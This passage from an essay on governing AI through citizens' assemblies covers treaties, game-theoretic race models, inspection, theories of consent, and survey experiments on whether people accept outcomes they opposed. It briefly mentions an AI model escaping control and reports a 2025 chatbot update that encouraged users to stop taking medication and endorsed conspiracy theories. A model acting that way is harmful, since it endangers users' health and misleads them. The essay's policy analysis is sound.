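A treaty would reach further, although only to the states that joined it. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If its members cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority, with support from both rich and developing countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could let a global assembly propose similar adjustments for governments to vote on, which would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty each time models improved.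 But the United States and China would have to ratify the original agreement, and either could later withdraw.

### Force without a court

Landemore does not expect her proposed global constitution for AI to bind anyone as a treaty does. Her model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners cite it, and states that flout it damage their reputations. She concedes that many of its signatories break it daily. In her view, a shared norm would still give a coalition something to coordinate around, which it now lacks.

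She also suggests material penalties. Countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, favourable terms for chips and computing power, and diplomatic credibility. These penalties would hurt the United States less than most of the world, because its companies design most advanced AI chips and rent out much of the computing power. A coalition trying to penalise the United States would need the Netherlands and Taiwan, which control essential steps in making the chips, but both rely on American goodwill. The threat is more convincing against a middle-sized country with a promising developer.

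Speed is the more serious difficulty. The UN took 18 years to turn the Universal Declaration into two treaties, which took another ten to come into force. Landemore says that soft law takes on weight over decades, yet she proposes an online consultation because the world may not have even a few years. An early text could still influence the first laws and company policies, since drafters could copy from it, but no one could rely on it to restrain a government that thought it was about to win.

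### A witness between rivals

Landemore's later essay with Tang offers a way for an assembly to have influence without the power to bind anyone. Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The race with China is the best excuse for the race among companies, since American developers and officials argue against binding rules on the ground that China would win.

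Landemore and Tang think these races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. If they were prisoner's dilemmas, as many people think, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and only a powerful world authority could stop them. In a stag hunt, which is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that another will.

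The table uses invented numbers to make the argument easier to check. Two developers each decide whether to pace or race, and the table shows the benefit to one of them.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pace | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival will pace, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3. Pacing is therefore better only when *p* is above 75%. Two developers who both want a slowdown, but are each only 70% sure that the other will pace, will both race.

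Coordination is harder with more companies. If six companies have to hold back together and each decides independently, a company that needs to be 75% sure that all five others will hold back must be about 94.4% sure of each one, because 0.944⁵ is about 0.75.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the rivals need assurance rather than coercion. Assurance requires a way for each side to verify whether the others are keeping to the agreement, and a witness whom all sides believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verification. But they would work by arrangement with the developers and judge them against the developers' own risk thresholds, which is unlikely to satisfy a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the developers and national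 governments.

The argument depends on racing alone being worth less than pacing together. Suppose a developer that races while its rival paces gets 5, because the lead brings lasting profit or power. Racing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, while pacing is still worth 4*p*. Pacing would be better only if *p* were above 150%, which is impossible. Assurance alone cannot solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race and get 5 instead of 4.

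The main question is whether the real payoff is nearer 3 or 5. Landemore and Tang's argument fits the lower number, because in their view a race could end in disaster even for the side that was ahead. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or who expects a few months' lead to bring permanent military superiority, would choose the higher number. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown, so many people close to the technology seem to think pacing together is worth more. Governments may not agree, and their estimates are the ones that matter in the outer race.

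Inspection can still make cooperation worthwhile at the higher number if discovery has consequences. Suppose inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a secret race early enough for the other side to resume, after which both get 3. Racing against a rival that paces is then worth 5 − 2*d*, which is below 4 only if *d* is more than one-half. With a 90% chance of detection, it is worth 3.2. The side that kept its word also does better than it would without inspection, because it usually finds out in time. At that detection rate, pacing is the better choice once *p* is above about 27%.

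A credible witness would make the inspectors' reports more likely to be believed. If inspectors caught 90% of violations but the other side believed only half of their reports, the effective detection rate would be 45%. Racing alone would again be worth more than 4, and the agreement would collapse.

It is less clear that a citizens' assembly is the right witness. Ordinary members cannot inspect a data centre, and the inspection may be the hardest part. On ChinaTalk, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. At the Broadband Breakfast panel, Frazier said only those with access to enough computing power can do the research needed to hold developers to account. An assembly would have to choose inspectors, hear an accusation and a reply, and publish its view. That would help if the rivals distrusted the inspectors' loyalties, but it would not strengthen weak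 evidence.

The Chinese and US governments would also have reasons to distrust the assembly itself. Each might suspect the other of influencing its own citizens on the panel, and some members could not speak freely. International inspectors already monitor nuclear material in many countries without a lay assembly's endorsement, although states often dispute their findings. A mixed team of inspectors reporting to a board chosen by lottery might be more credible than either the inspectors or the board alone, but nobody has tried it.

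Another way to make pacing safer is to reduce its drawbacks. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records Tang telling a Japanese programme that checks on AI must be open and verifiable, but that not everything has to slow down. Tang said safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating and should receive the computing power intended for poorly understood systems. If this raised the value of pacing alone from 0 to 1 in the first table, the trust required would fall from 75% to about 67%.

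### What the UN can and cannot do

The UN would be the natural body to convene such an assembly, and it has started to build institutions for AI. According to Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, a Scientific Panel of 40 researchers gathers evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance is supposed to turn it into direction for policymakers. The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva later that month.

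Neither body has a built-in way to consider citizens' conclusions. Before the session, the Citizens' Track on AI asked the leaders of these new institutions to create "docking points", where officials would have to hear and consider evidence from public deliberations around the world. It named the Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as the main opportunities. By the end of July, the campaign was publishing recommendations for the next Dialogue.

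In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) also asked for a formal route for evidence from stakeholders, named people responsible for each area of work, and a regular cycle of reports. They suggested the Universal Periodic Review as an inspiration. In that process, other UN members review each country's human rights record every few years, and the country has to state which of their recommendations it accepts. If an assembly's report went through a similar review, governments would have to answer it in public. That would be the second degree of force in the earlier table, and much more than the 2021 Global Assembly obtained at Glasgow.

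The UN is unlikely to supply anything stronger. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told a Security Council debate that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. That position leaves some room for docking points, since a duty to reply is not central control, but very little for an assembly with power over training runs in California.

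### Don't elected bodies already have the mandate?

Making an assembly's conclusions binding nearly always requires a parliament or a treaty, so it is fair to ask why the parliament shouldn't decide instead. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich made a broad version of this objection in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). He argued that more public participation in AI governance would largely duplicate existing democratic institutions and would demand so much time and effort that it could create new injustices.

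Every eligible voter has a chance to choose elected politicians and later to remove them, whereas assembly members answer to nobody once the assembly ends. Landemore's views are unlikely to reassure politicians on this point. In her book *Politics Without Politicians*, she calls electoral democracy "beyond repair" and proposes that ordinary citizens rule directly. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* objects that her proposals for saving democracy would make it undemocratic. One can support an assembly on AI without accepting her view of elections, but a government that suspects assemblies are meant to replace it will be slow to give them power.

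Supporters of assemblies often reply that legislatures have failed to act. Frazier noted in June 2026 that Congress had passed nothing in response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and he expects distrust of elected bodies to grow as AI outpaces them. He may be right, but a legislature doesn't lose its authority by being slow, and Congress may have declined to regulate because voters didn't want it to. An assembly could help show whether that was the reason. If a well-informed cross-section of voters wanted limits that Congress had refused to consider, members of Congress would find inaction harder to defend.

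The better reply to Himmelreich's objection is that any elected body leaves out most of humanity. Congress has a mandate to regulate OpenAI, but the people of Nigeria and Indonesia, who may suffer if one of OpenAI's models escapes, can't vote in American elections. The objection is therefore strong against a national assembly on a national matter but much weaker against a global one. Even so, this doesn't give 100 people chosen by lottery the authority of an elected body. Abiri's first principle for AI regulation is that societies should make the rules in places they already recognise as authoritative, and no global assembly has that recognition yet. Abiri also wants people to be able to challenge a rule and get an impartial review, which becomes more important as the assembly's power grows.

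A sensible compromise would give an assembly real influence but leave the last word with elected politicians. The United States used a similar arrangement to close military bases after the Cold War. Members of Congress agreed that some bases should go, but each fought to keep the one at home. So Congress created independent commissions to draw up lists of bases to close. Once the president had approved a list, it took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days, which it never did.

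An assembly's limit on AI risk could work the same way. The members would propose it, the president would accept it or send it back, and it would become law unless Congress voted it down. Elected politicians would remain responsible, because they would have passed the original statute and could overrule the result. But inaction by Congress would favour the assembly, whereas today it favours whichever developer is moving fastest. Politicians who privately wanted a limit could let it pass without voting for it.

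A global version would need a treaty whose members could reject an assembly's proposals by, say, a two-thirds vote. The United States and China would each probably demand its own veto before joining. An agreement might require those vetoes, but they would leave the two governments in control of the pace of AI, and Landemore and Tang want the assembly to be independent of both.

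## Can a sample's agreement stand in for everyone's consent?

A treaty or statute could force AI developers to obey an assembly's limit on risk. It would also commit billions of people, almost all of whom had no part in the assembly, to living with whatever risk it allowed. Governments usually answer the objection that people did not take part in a decision by pointing to elections. A global assembly has no electorate, so its supporters point instead to the agreement of a sample of people like everyone else. Whether that agreement is enough depends on what consent is and why it matters, which philosophers have disputed since at least the seventeenth century.

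### Four kinds of consent

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without actually consenting to it. Once people have agreed to form a community, its majority can decide for all of them, but the original agreement has to come from each person.

Actual consent to a decision about AI would mean asking everyone. More than 2 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people are children, who can't give valid consent to much. Interviewing the remaining 5.8 billion or so for an hour each would take nearly 3 million interviewers a full year. Even if 99.9% of the adults said yes, almost 6 million would have refused, and under a strict reading of actual consent, each of them would have a veto.

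Locke knew that few people had ever expressly agreed to be governed, so he argued that consent could also be tacit. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads has agreed to obey its laws while there. David Hume objected in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language has no real choice about staying. He compared Locke's argument to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

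A. John Simmons's *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) sets out when silence counts as agreement. People must know that someone is asking for their consent. They need an easy way to object and a reasonable period to do it in, they must know when that period ends, and objecting must not harm them too much. A board meeting can meet these conditions if the chair asks for objections and waits. Eight billion people's silence about frontier AI meets almost none of them. Most have never been asked, and objectors could not move anywhere beyond the reach of a runaway AI system.

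Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under stated conditions. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or aims. A philosopher can do this alone, without asking eight billion people, but the answer depends heavily on the conditions. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would compare arrangements by their worst outcomes, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would pick the one with the best average outcome. Harsanyi's choosers might accept a small chance of extinction in return for great wealth, and Rawls's would probably refuse, although Rawls designed his argument for a society's basic institutions and not for single gambles.

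The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied to Rawls that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Such a contract may help show that an arrangement is fair, but nobody has promised anything.

David Estlund proposed a fourth kind, normative consent, in *Democratic Authority* (2008). In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger refuses to take orders. Estlund argues that because the refusal is wrong, it has no effect, and the attendant has the same authority as if the passenger had agreed. An assembly could claim authority over the world in this way only if it would be wrong for people to reject that authority. This condition is demanding but not absurd, and Estlund uses similar reasoning for juries, which are also chosen largely by lottery and whose verdicts bind defendants who never agreed to them. The alternative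 to courts is private revenge, so people ought to accept some such system. An assembly on AI would have to show that the alternative to it was comparably bad.

### The substitution argument

A mini-public obtains no actual or tacit consent from anyone outside the room. It can provide evidence of hypothetical consent, and better evidence than a philosopher's imagination, because real people have done the deliberating. The argument for letting their agreement substitute for everyone's has four steps:

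1. The sample mirrors the public.
2. Deliberation informs the sample.
3. So the sample's verdict is what the public would think if it were informed.
4. So the public has reason to accept the verdict.

Step 1 is at best approximately true, even without sampling error, because a panel that meets all its quotas can still differ from the public in traits nobody recorded. For AI, the most important of these could be willingness to take risks.

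The evidence for step 2 is better. Members of mini-publics usually learn something, and Luskin and colleagues found only weak evidence that discussion distorts their views. But experts disagree about the dangers of frontier AI, so two panels that heard from different experts could reach opposite verdicts even if both were well informed by the usual tests.

That causes trouble for step 3, because what the public would think if informed then depends on who informs them. Also, if billions of people studied the question, churches, companies and political parties would campaign, and people would argue with their families for months. A hundred strangers with a facilitator may reason better than that, but they are a poor simulation of how the public would reach a view.

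An outsider also has trouble working out what she would have concluded. Suppose two panels of 100 people consider the same proposal, and support rises from 60 to 70 in both.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| In favour at the start | 60 | 60 |
| Supporters who stayed in favour | 60 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Opponents who changed their minds | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| In favour at the end | 70 | 70 |

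An opponent of the proposal can infer from Panel A that people who start with her view usually keep it. From Panel B she can infer that three-quarters of them end up supporting the proposal, which is a good reason to reconsider. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) draws a related distinction between uniform shifts of opinion in a group and a reordering of its members' views. It notes that research on polarisation typically tracks changes in a group's average or spread, which can miss this difference. An assembly that wants outsiders to learn from its verdict should therefore publish how many members changed their views in each direction, and ideally which arguments persuaded them.

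Step 4 is weak even if the other three hold. A patient might well agree to an operation if she understood it as her surgeon does. If she is unconscious, the surgeon may rely on what she would want, but not if she is awake and says no. Likewise, an informed panel's verdict gives the public a reason to reconsider, but it takes another argument to show that the public has a duty to go along with it. Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that whoever knows better is entitled to rule.

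### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known criticism of the substitution argument in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017). She considers mini-publics with the power to make binding decisions, and asks why people outside them should accept the results. Supporters claim that a mini-public is both a mirror, because its members resemble the population, and a filter, because deliberation replaces raw opinions with considered ones. Lafont argues that neither claim can support the other.

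If the assembly deserves power because deliberation improves its judgements, its resemblance to the public matters only if that improves them too. Courts remove biased jurors to get fairer verdicts, and on a complex subject a panel of experts might do better than a random group with a few days' training. It is very unlikely that a representative sample would always judge best. The same reasoning also weakens the case for elections. Lafont asks why people should be allowed to vote if the public's views before deliberation deserve no special hearing.

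If an assembly deserves power because its members are like everyone else, deliberation undermines its claim to that power. A sample of the public speaks for the public in the way an opinion poll does until deliberation starts to change its members' minds. Deliberation is meant to do this, and afterwards the members know more than other citizens and often disagree with them. Lafont calls it "a clear case of usurpation" to present their voice as the people's.

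She also accepts that members are like the rest of us in being ordinary people without donors or careers to protect. But she argues that a diverse sample cannot share everyone's values, because people's values conflict. Somebody who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty cannot also trust opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce, and an assembly contains people who would side with each. Outsiders therefore have to find out which side the majority took before they can tell whether it speaks for them, and by then they are relying on their own judgement instead of the assembly's.

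Asking outsiders to obey anyway is asking for what Lafont calls blind deference. In reply to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) distinguishes three meanings of the term. People can defer without knowing anything about the issue, without any reason for choosing the person they defer to, or without any reason to expect that person's decisions to match their own considered views. Lafont objects only to the last, which she compares to choosing a candidate by tossing a coin. So on Lafont's account, voters who know nothing about machine learning can still govern themselves by following a party or campaign group that shares their values.

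Lafont thinks avoiding public argument also makes decisions fragile. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a commission, partly representative of ordinary people, to keep criminal sentencing away from politicians who exploit public anger after a horrible crime. Lafont replies that no amount of anger is likely to bring back the death penalty in Europe, because an overwhelming majority of citizens there have settled the question for themselves. A politician could easily attack a limit on AI risk that only 100 people understood, for example by blaming it for delaying a cancer drug.

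### Replies to Lafont

James Fishkin accepts most of Lafont's description but disagrees with her conclusion. Governments have to act on some version of public opinion, and he would rather they acted on the considered one. In a 2011 deliberative poll he cites, support for privatising Japan's pensions fell from 69% to 29% once participants had thought about carrying the investment risk themselves. He compares acting on the earlier opinion to convicting a defendant on a jury vote taken before the trial instead of after it.

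Fishkin also denies that outsiders would follow blindly, since they can read the reasons for such a large change. That is a fair answer when there is one obvious reason, as in Japan, but it works less well when members split over values. The Japanese case also doesn't show that a mini-public can decide for everyone, because an elected government made the decision on pensions and could have ignored the poll. Fishkin's preferred remedy is the national holiday for deliberation that he and Ackerman proposed, which would leave few outsiders if nearly everyone took part.

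Mark Warren and John Gastil propose a more modest role for mini-publics. Nobody has time to study every public issue, so people already rely on proxies such as parties, newspapers and doctors. Warren and Gastil argue that a mini-public can be a particularly trustworthy proxy, because its members have studied the issue and have nothing to gain from misleading anyone. Oregon has used mini-publics this way. A panel of about 20 voters studies a ballot measure and writes a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet before the electorate votes. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of the debate over Lafont's book of that name, describes Warren's further suggestion that many mini-publics could each take on a different issue, so that people could closely follow the ones they cared about and trust the rest.

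This meets much of Lafont's objection, because voters keep the decision and can ignore the advice. Robert Goodin, another of her critics, suggests that even deferring to a majority might not be blind, because under certain conditions majority rule gives a person their own way more often than any other procedure. Lafont agrees that someone who followed the majority for that reason would not be deferring blindly. But the reason fails for anyone who knows she is usually in the minority, as a very cautious person might be on AI. Unlike Oregon's, a trusted proxy for the whole world also has no vote in which people can use its advice.

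Hélène Landemore replies that a lottery is itself a form of democratic representation. Elections favour people who are rich, confident or well connected, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of power, and frequent rotation makes that chance realistic. This is quite persuasive for a small town, but rotation could not give most people a realistic chance of serving in a global assembly. If the world convened a new assembly of 100 people every week for 80 years, it would seat 416,000 people, and someone alive throughout would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of ever serving, even if the population didn't grow.

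In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that equal access to a body makes it more democratic, but that its legitimacy depends on authorisation by a majority. A country could hold a referendum on whether to set up a chamber chosen by lottery. People who lost a later decision in that chamber would at least have had a vote on whether it should exist. The world has no way to hold such a referendum, so by Landemore's standard a global assembly could be quite democratic and still lack authorisation.

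### Mini-publics that Lafont would welcome

Lafont does recommend some uses of mini-publics, and three of them would suit AI. In a contestatory use, when an assembly's considered view differs from majority opinion, a minority can cite it to make the majority think again. If most voters in a country want AI development to speed up, people who want it to slow down could cite an assembly that agreed with them, and their opponents could do the same in the reverse case.

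An assembly can be put to vigilant use when it agrees with the public but the law does not. Officials often dismiss a popular policy by saying that voters don't understand its consequences. If an assembly has studied those consequences and still supports the policy, officials can no longer use that excuse. Lafont's example is background checks on American gun sales, which 85% of the population supported but the legislature did not pass.

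Anticipatory uses of mini-publics deal with subjects on which most people have no opinion yet because they don't know what is at stake. Lafont gives the examples of gene editing and trade agreements negotiated in secret, and she expects mini-publics to do the most for democracy in international processes of this kind. The members would identify which decisions are important enough that everyone needs to hear about them, and the wider public would then argue about what to do. An AI assembly used this way would succeed if millions of people started arguing about its report, including people who thought it was wrong.

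She leaves a small opening for mini-publics to share real power with institutions, such as courts, that for good reasons already work without direct approval from voters. She thinks this might make the system as a whole neither more nor less democratic. A panel that reviewed whether evaluators had correctly applied a legal limit on AI risk would suit this role better than one that set the limit.

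### Resemblance, authority and organisation

Much of this dispute comes from the different meanings of "represent", which Hanna Pitkin distinguished in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). On one view, which she traces to Thomas Hobbes, a representative is someone authorized to act for others. On another, a representative is someone who must answer to them afterwards. Pitkin found both incomplete because they describe how representation begins or ends but not what the representative should do in between. A third view treats representation as resemblance, as when a map represents a coastline. Pitkin herself held that political representation means acting in people's interest "in a manner responsive to them".

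A global assembly would do well on resemblance but badly on authorisation and accountability. No one outside it has authorised its members, and they go home when it ends, so nobody can remove them or make them defend their votes. Organisers could add some accountability by requiring the assembly to publish its reasons and answer written objections before its final vote. That would not authorise the members, but it would make them more responsive to outsiders, which mattered most to Pitkin.

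Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, the political scientists who want research on AI and democracy to turn towards lasting publics, would look for representation in groups such as unions, churches and parties rather than in a sample. They argue that people form their views and take part in politics through these groups, and that losers accept a decision partly because their group will bargain again over the next one. Farrell and Han describe ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some ISAIAH members were furious and others approved. The coalition had years of practice at negotiating differences, and it held together and helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023.

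The 30 members who lose a 70–30 vote in an assembly have no organisation that can demand something in return or reopen the question, and neither do the people outside who agree with them. Farrell and Han are right that this makes an assembly's decisions less stable. But organised groups leave out unorganised people, whom a lottery can find, and few organisations speak for ordinary people across rich and poor countries. Bargaining can also be slow. Another of Farrell and Han's examples, an American dispute over how an algorithm should allocate donated kidneys, took ten years to settle. An assembly could at least invite unions, religious bodies and patients' groups to give evidence, so that they could take up its report afterwards.

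### If 70 of 100 members accept a 1% risk

Suppose an assembly of 100 people considers a planned AI system. Suppose also that the experts agree, unlikely as that is, that the system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure many diseases and make most people much richer. After hearing evidence for weeks, 70 members vote to accept the risk and 30 vote against.

The vote is valuable evidence of informed opinion. It suggests that most people would accept the risk if they heard the same case, and their reasons would be understandable. About 60 million people die each year. If the system prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 82 million lives, or 1% of humanity, in about 14 years. Members could reasonably reject that calculation, because it ignores everyone who would otherwise be born later and treats a small chance of losing the whole species as no worse than the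 certain loss of 82 million people. The vote also suggests that around 2.5 billion people would say no even after hearing the full case.

The vote doesn't settle who has the authority to decide. Even 100 votes would not give the assembly that authority, though if a treaty had already granted it, 70 might be enough under its rules. Estlund's normative consent, which binds people who would be wrong to refuse consent, doesn't supply the authority either. It is wrong to refuse to help crash victims, but it isn't obviously wrong to refuse to accept a 1% chance that your children will die.

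The answer could change if the alternative were worse. Suppose developers were already racing towards systems with a 5% chance of killing everyone, and the assembly's terms would cut this to 1%. Rejecting the assembly's authority would then leave everyone in greater danger, which is much harder to defend. An assembly therefore has a stronger claim to authority when it reduces a risk that others are imposing than when it approves a new one.

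People who refuse consent can't have an absolute veto, because nearly everything people do puts somebody else at slight risk, and a veto for everyone would rule out driving a car or flying a plane over a village. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable rule. Each person has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, since drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads.

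The AI system would have difficulty passing Hansson's test, because a farmer in Chad would face the same 1% risk as a shareholder in San Francisco and might get very little of the benefit. The assembly could make its approval conditional on sharing the gains, and some of the 30 might then change their votes. But societies usually make risky activities acceptable by compensating the victims, and this catastrophe would leave nobody alive to compensate.

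People who want the system have claims too, since someone dying of a disease it could cure would lose a great deal if the 30 got their way. Still, most moral traditions treat exposing a person to danger as worse than failing to provide a benefit, so those who want to go ahead bear the heavier burden of justification. A vote to stop restricts developers and makes patients wait, but it doesn't itself expose bystanders to a new danger, unless a less careful developer takes the lead as a result. It is therefore reasonable to require more than a bare majority, and more than a sample, to impose the risk, and to require less to refuse it.

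### Consent assemblies for personal data

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a literal form of consent by sample, in which "consent assemblies" would replace the consent notices on websites. Hardly anyone reads the notices, and an individual can't sensibly consent on behalf of the friends who appear in her photographs. A randomly selected panel would hear from companies, lawyers and engineers, then accept a particular use of data, accept it with conditions, or reject it. Its decision would become the default for everyone.

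Kyi and colleagues work through two invented cases. In one, a panel lets websites collect data to improve their design, but not to run advertising experiments on users. In the other, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photographs that people uploaded to various platforms years ago, and the panel refuses because the users could not have foreseen this use when they signed up. The researchers wrote both outcomes, which sound sensible, but nobody has yet tested a consent assembly. One outside expert on mini-publics did check whether the cases were realistic.

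Kyi and colleagues suggest three ways to handle dissent. Assemblies would pass on only recommendations with at least 75% support. Groups with particular reasons for concern, such as children or people who depend on accessibility features, could have their own assemblies. Anyone who disliked the collective decision could opt out of it. Kyi and colleagues admit that their scheme would still reduce individual autonomy and that it fits poorly with European data protection law, under which consent should be specific and is treated as an individual's choice. As a fallback, they suggest that assemblies could recommend default settings for individuals to accept or change.

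This is acceptable mainly because people can opt out. A person who knows she can leave without losing much, and chooses to stay, comes close to meeting Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. That makes the proposal promising for many questions about chatbots, such as whether a developer may train on conversations. It can't be extended to catastrophic risk, because nobody can opt out of living on the same planet as a dangerous AI system. Separate assemblies have the same limit. If an assembly of parents refused the 1% risk and the general assembly accepted it, the parents would still be exposed to it.

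The 75% threshold would also protect people less in AI development, because a developer can currently proceed without an assembly's consent. Under Kyi and colleagues' scheme, a company could not use the data without consent.

### Must consent be revocable?

Kyi and colleagues would reconvene an assembly, with new members, whenever technology or the law changed. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue more generally that the consent of the governed is a continuing process that must include the power to withdraw it. They complain that research on "democratic" AI has focused almost entirely on public input before a system's release. People also need a way to object once they have experience of the system.

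Dai and colleagues propose a system for collecting individual reports of harm and looking for patterns in them, much as American health agencies do with vaccine side effects. In April 2025, users complained online that an update had made ChatGPT encourage people to stop taking medication and endorse conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues think the complaints worked partly because the problem was funny and shocking enough to spread. Subtler harms need an organised reporting channel. Who runs it matters, because a developer can ignore the reports it collects, while an outside body can publish them but can't change the system.

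Locke, whom Dai and colleagues cite on the consent of the governed, only partly supports the idea that consent can be revoked. He held that a person who has expressly joined a political community is bound to it permanently, unless its government collapses or the community expels him. But he also held that the people together may remove a government that betrays their trust. His position is closer to a collective right of recall than to an individual right to opt out.

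Lafont adds that even revocable consent is not self-government. If citizens let a dictator decide everything, being able to dismiss him later would not make their country a democracy, because until then they would have no influence over what he did. The ability to revoke consent therefore doesn't fix the substitution argument, though it does limit the damage when a sample gets something wrong.

For AI, much depends on whether an action can be undone. A developer can withdraw a chatbot update within days, but not a model that people have already downloaded, and revoking consent after a catastrophe would not reverse it. An assembly could partly address this by approving a project in stages. If the 1% risk were spread evenly over ten stages of training, and a new panel stopped the work after three, people would have run a risk of about 0.3%. To know when to stop, the panel would need each stage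 to provide evidence about the danger of the next, and some dangers might give no warning.

Staged approval also prevents consent to one risk from being treated as consent to later ones. A person who accepts a 1% risk once has not agreed to take it every year, and 69 separate projects, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, would together carry about a 50% risk. Each panel that approves a new project should therefore state the total risk that earlier panels have accepted.

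Repeated decisions can favour the developer as well. Kyi and colleagues would let a company that was refused take a revised proposal to a new panel. If each panel had a 10% chance of saying yes because of who happened to be on it, a company that asked seven times would have about a 52% chance of at least one approval. A rule that allowed a new request only after the evidence had changed substantially would prevent this. People could still ask to withdraw consent at any time.

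## Do people who were not chosen accept the result?

A global assembly would have no court or electorate behind it, so it would need many of the billions of people outside it to think it had acted fairly, including people who disliked its conclusions. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision they opposed. They often study it through survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different accounts of how a decision was made and compare the groups' reactions.

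### An experiment in which everyone loses

In *Scaling Up?* (2022), Germann, Marien and Muradova asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week. Each respondent then read an invented account of how Ireland settled the question, and in every version the decision went against their view. The researchers studied only losers because winners tend to consider almost any procedure fair.

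Two details of the story varied at random: whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision, and what role a citizens' assembly played beforehand. The assembly either played no part, recommended the option the respondent opposed and was followed, or recommended the option the respondent favored and was overruled. The table gives average fairness ratings out of 10, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

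| Final decision by | No assembly | Assembly's advice followed | Assembly's advice overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Referendum | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Averaged over both rows, an assembly raised perceived fairness by about 1 point when its advice prevailed and by about half a point when it was overruled. A referendum raised it by 1.5 points. These effects are small to moderate relative to the spread of individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of 2.6.

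Respondents' willingness to accept the decision rose less, by 0.6 points if the assembly's advice prevailed and 1.2 points if there was a referendum. An overruled assembly made no detectable difference. Overruling an assembly therefore removed most of its benefit, but did not leave people more resentful than if it had never met. This should reassure a government that is nervous about commissioning one. However, a company could also benefit from an assembly it plans to ignore, since even an overruled assembly made the process look slightly fairer.

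The experiment can't fully explain why following the assembly's advice made people more willing to accept the result. Every respondent was given a result they opposed, so when parliament followed the advice, they also learned that a group of well-informed citizens had disagreed with them. Some may have accepted the result because they began to doubt their own view, rather than because parliament had respected the assembly.

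*Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham 2026), a September conference paper, reports an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. Citizens' assemblies made decisions seem more legitimate than taking no outside advice, but experts and written consultations produced larger gains. Only opinion polling made decisions seem less legitimate. Outside advice increased the perceived legitimacy of parliamentary decisions but not of referendums. It also improved the opinion that people on the losing side had of the process, without making them more willing to accept the outcome. Irish respondents did become slightly more accepting, perhaps because voters in Ireland have seen assemblies lead to constitutional change.

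### Do people like the assembly or its answer?

People might support an assembly only because they expect to like its conclusions. In spring 2020 researchers tested this with 14,043 respondents in 15 Western European countries. They told a random half what share of their compatriots agreed with them about European integration, social benefits and immigration. A panel chosen by lottery will probably lean the same way as its country, so this information changed what people expected an assembly to decide without changing the assembly itself.

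Respondents who learned that many others agreed with them became more favourable to an assembly on that issue. Support was higher among people with the most widely shared view than among those with the least widely shared one, by about 0.35 points out of 10 for immigration and 1.4 for social benefits. On social benefits, people with more widely shared views were more supportive even if they had received no figures on public opinion, presumably because they already knew what most people thought.

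Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, compared the influence of an assembly's outcome with that of its powers and design. They showed 2,039 German residents six pairs of imaginary citizen forums and asked which forum in each pair they preferred. Each forum had nine features, including its size, topic, powers and conclusion, which were set at random. Because the features varied independently, the others cancel out on average, and the difference in how often people chose binding and advisory forums is the effect of binding force alone.

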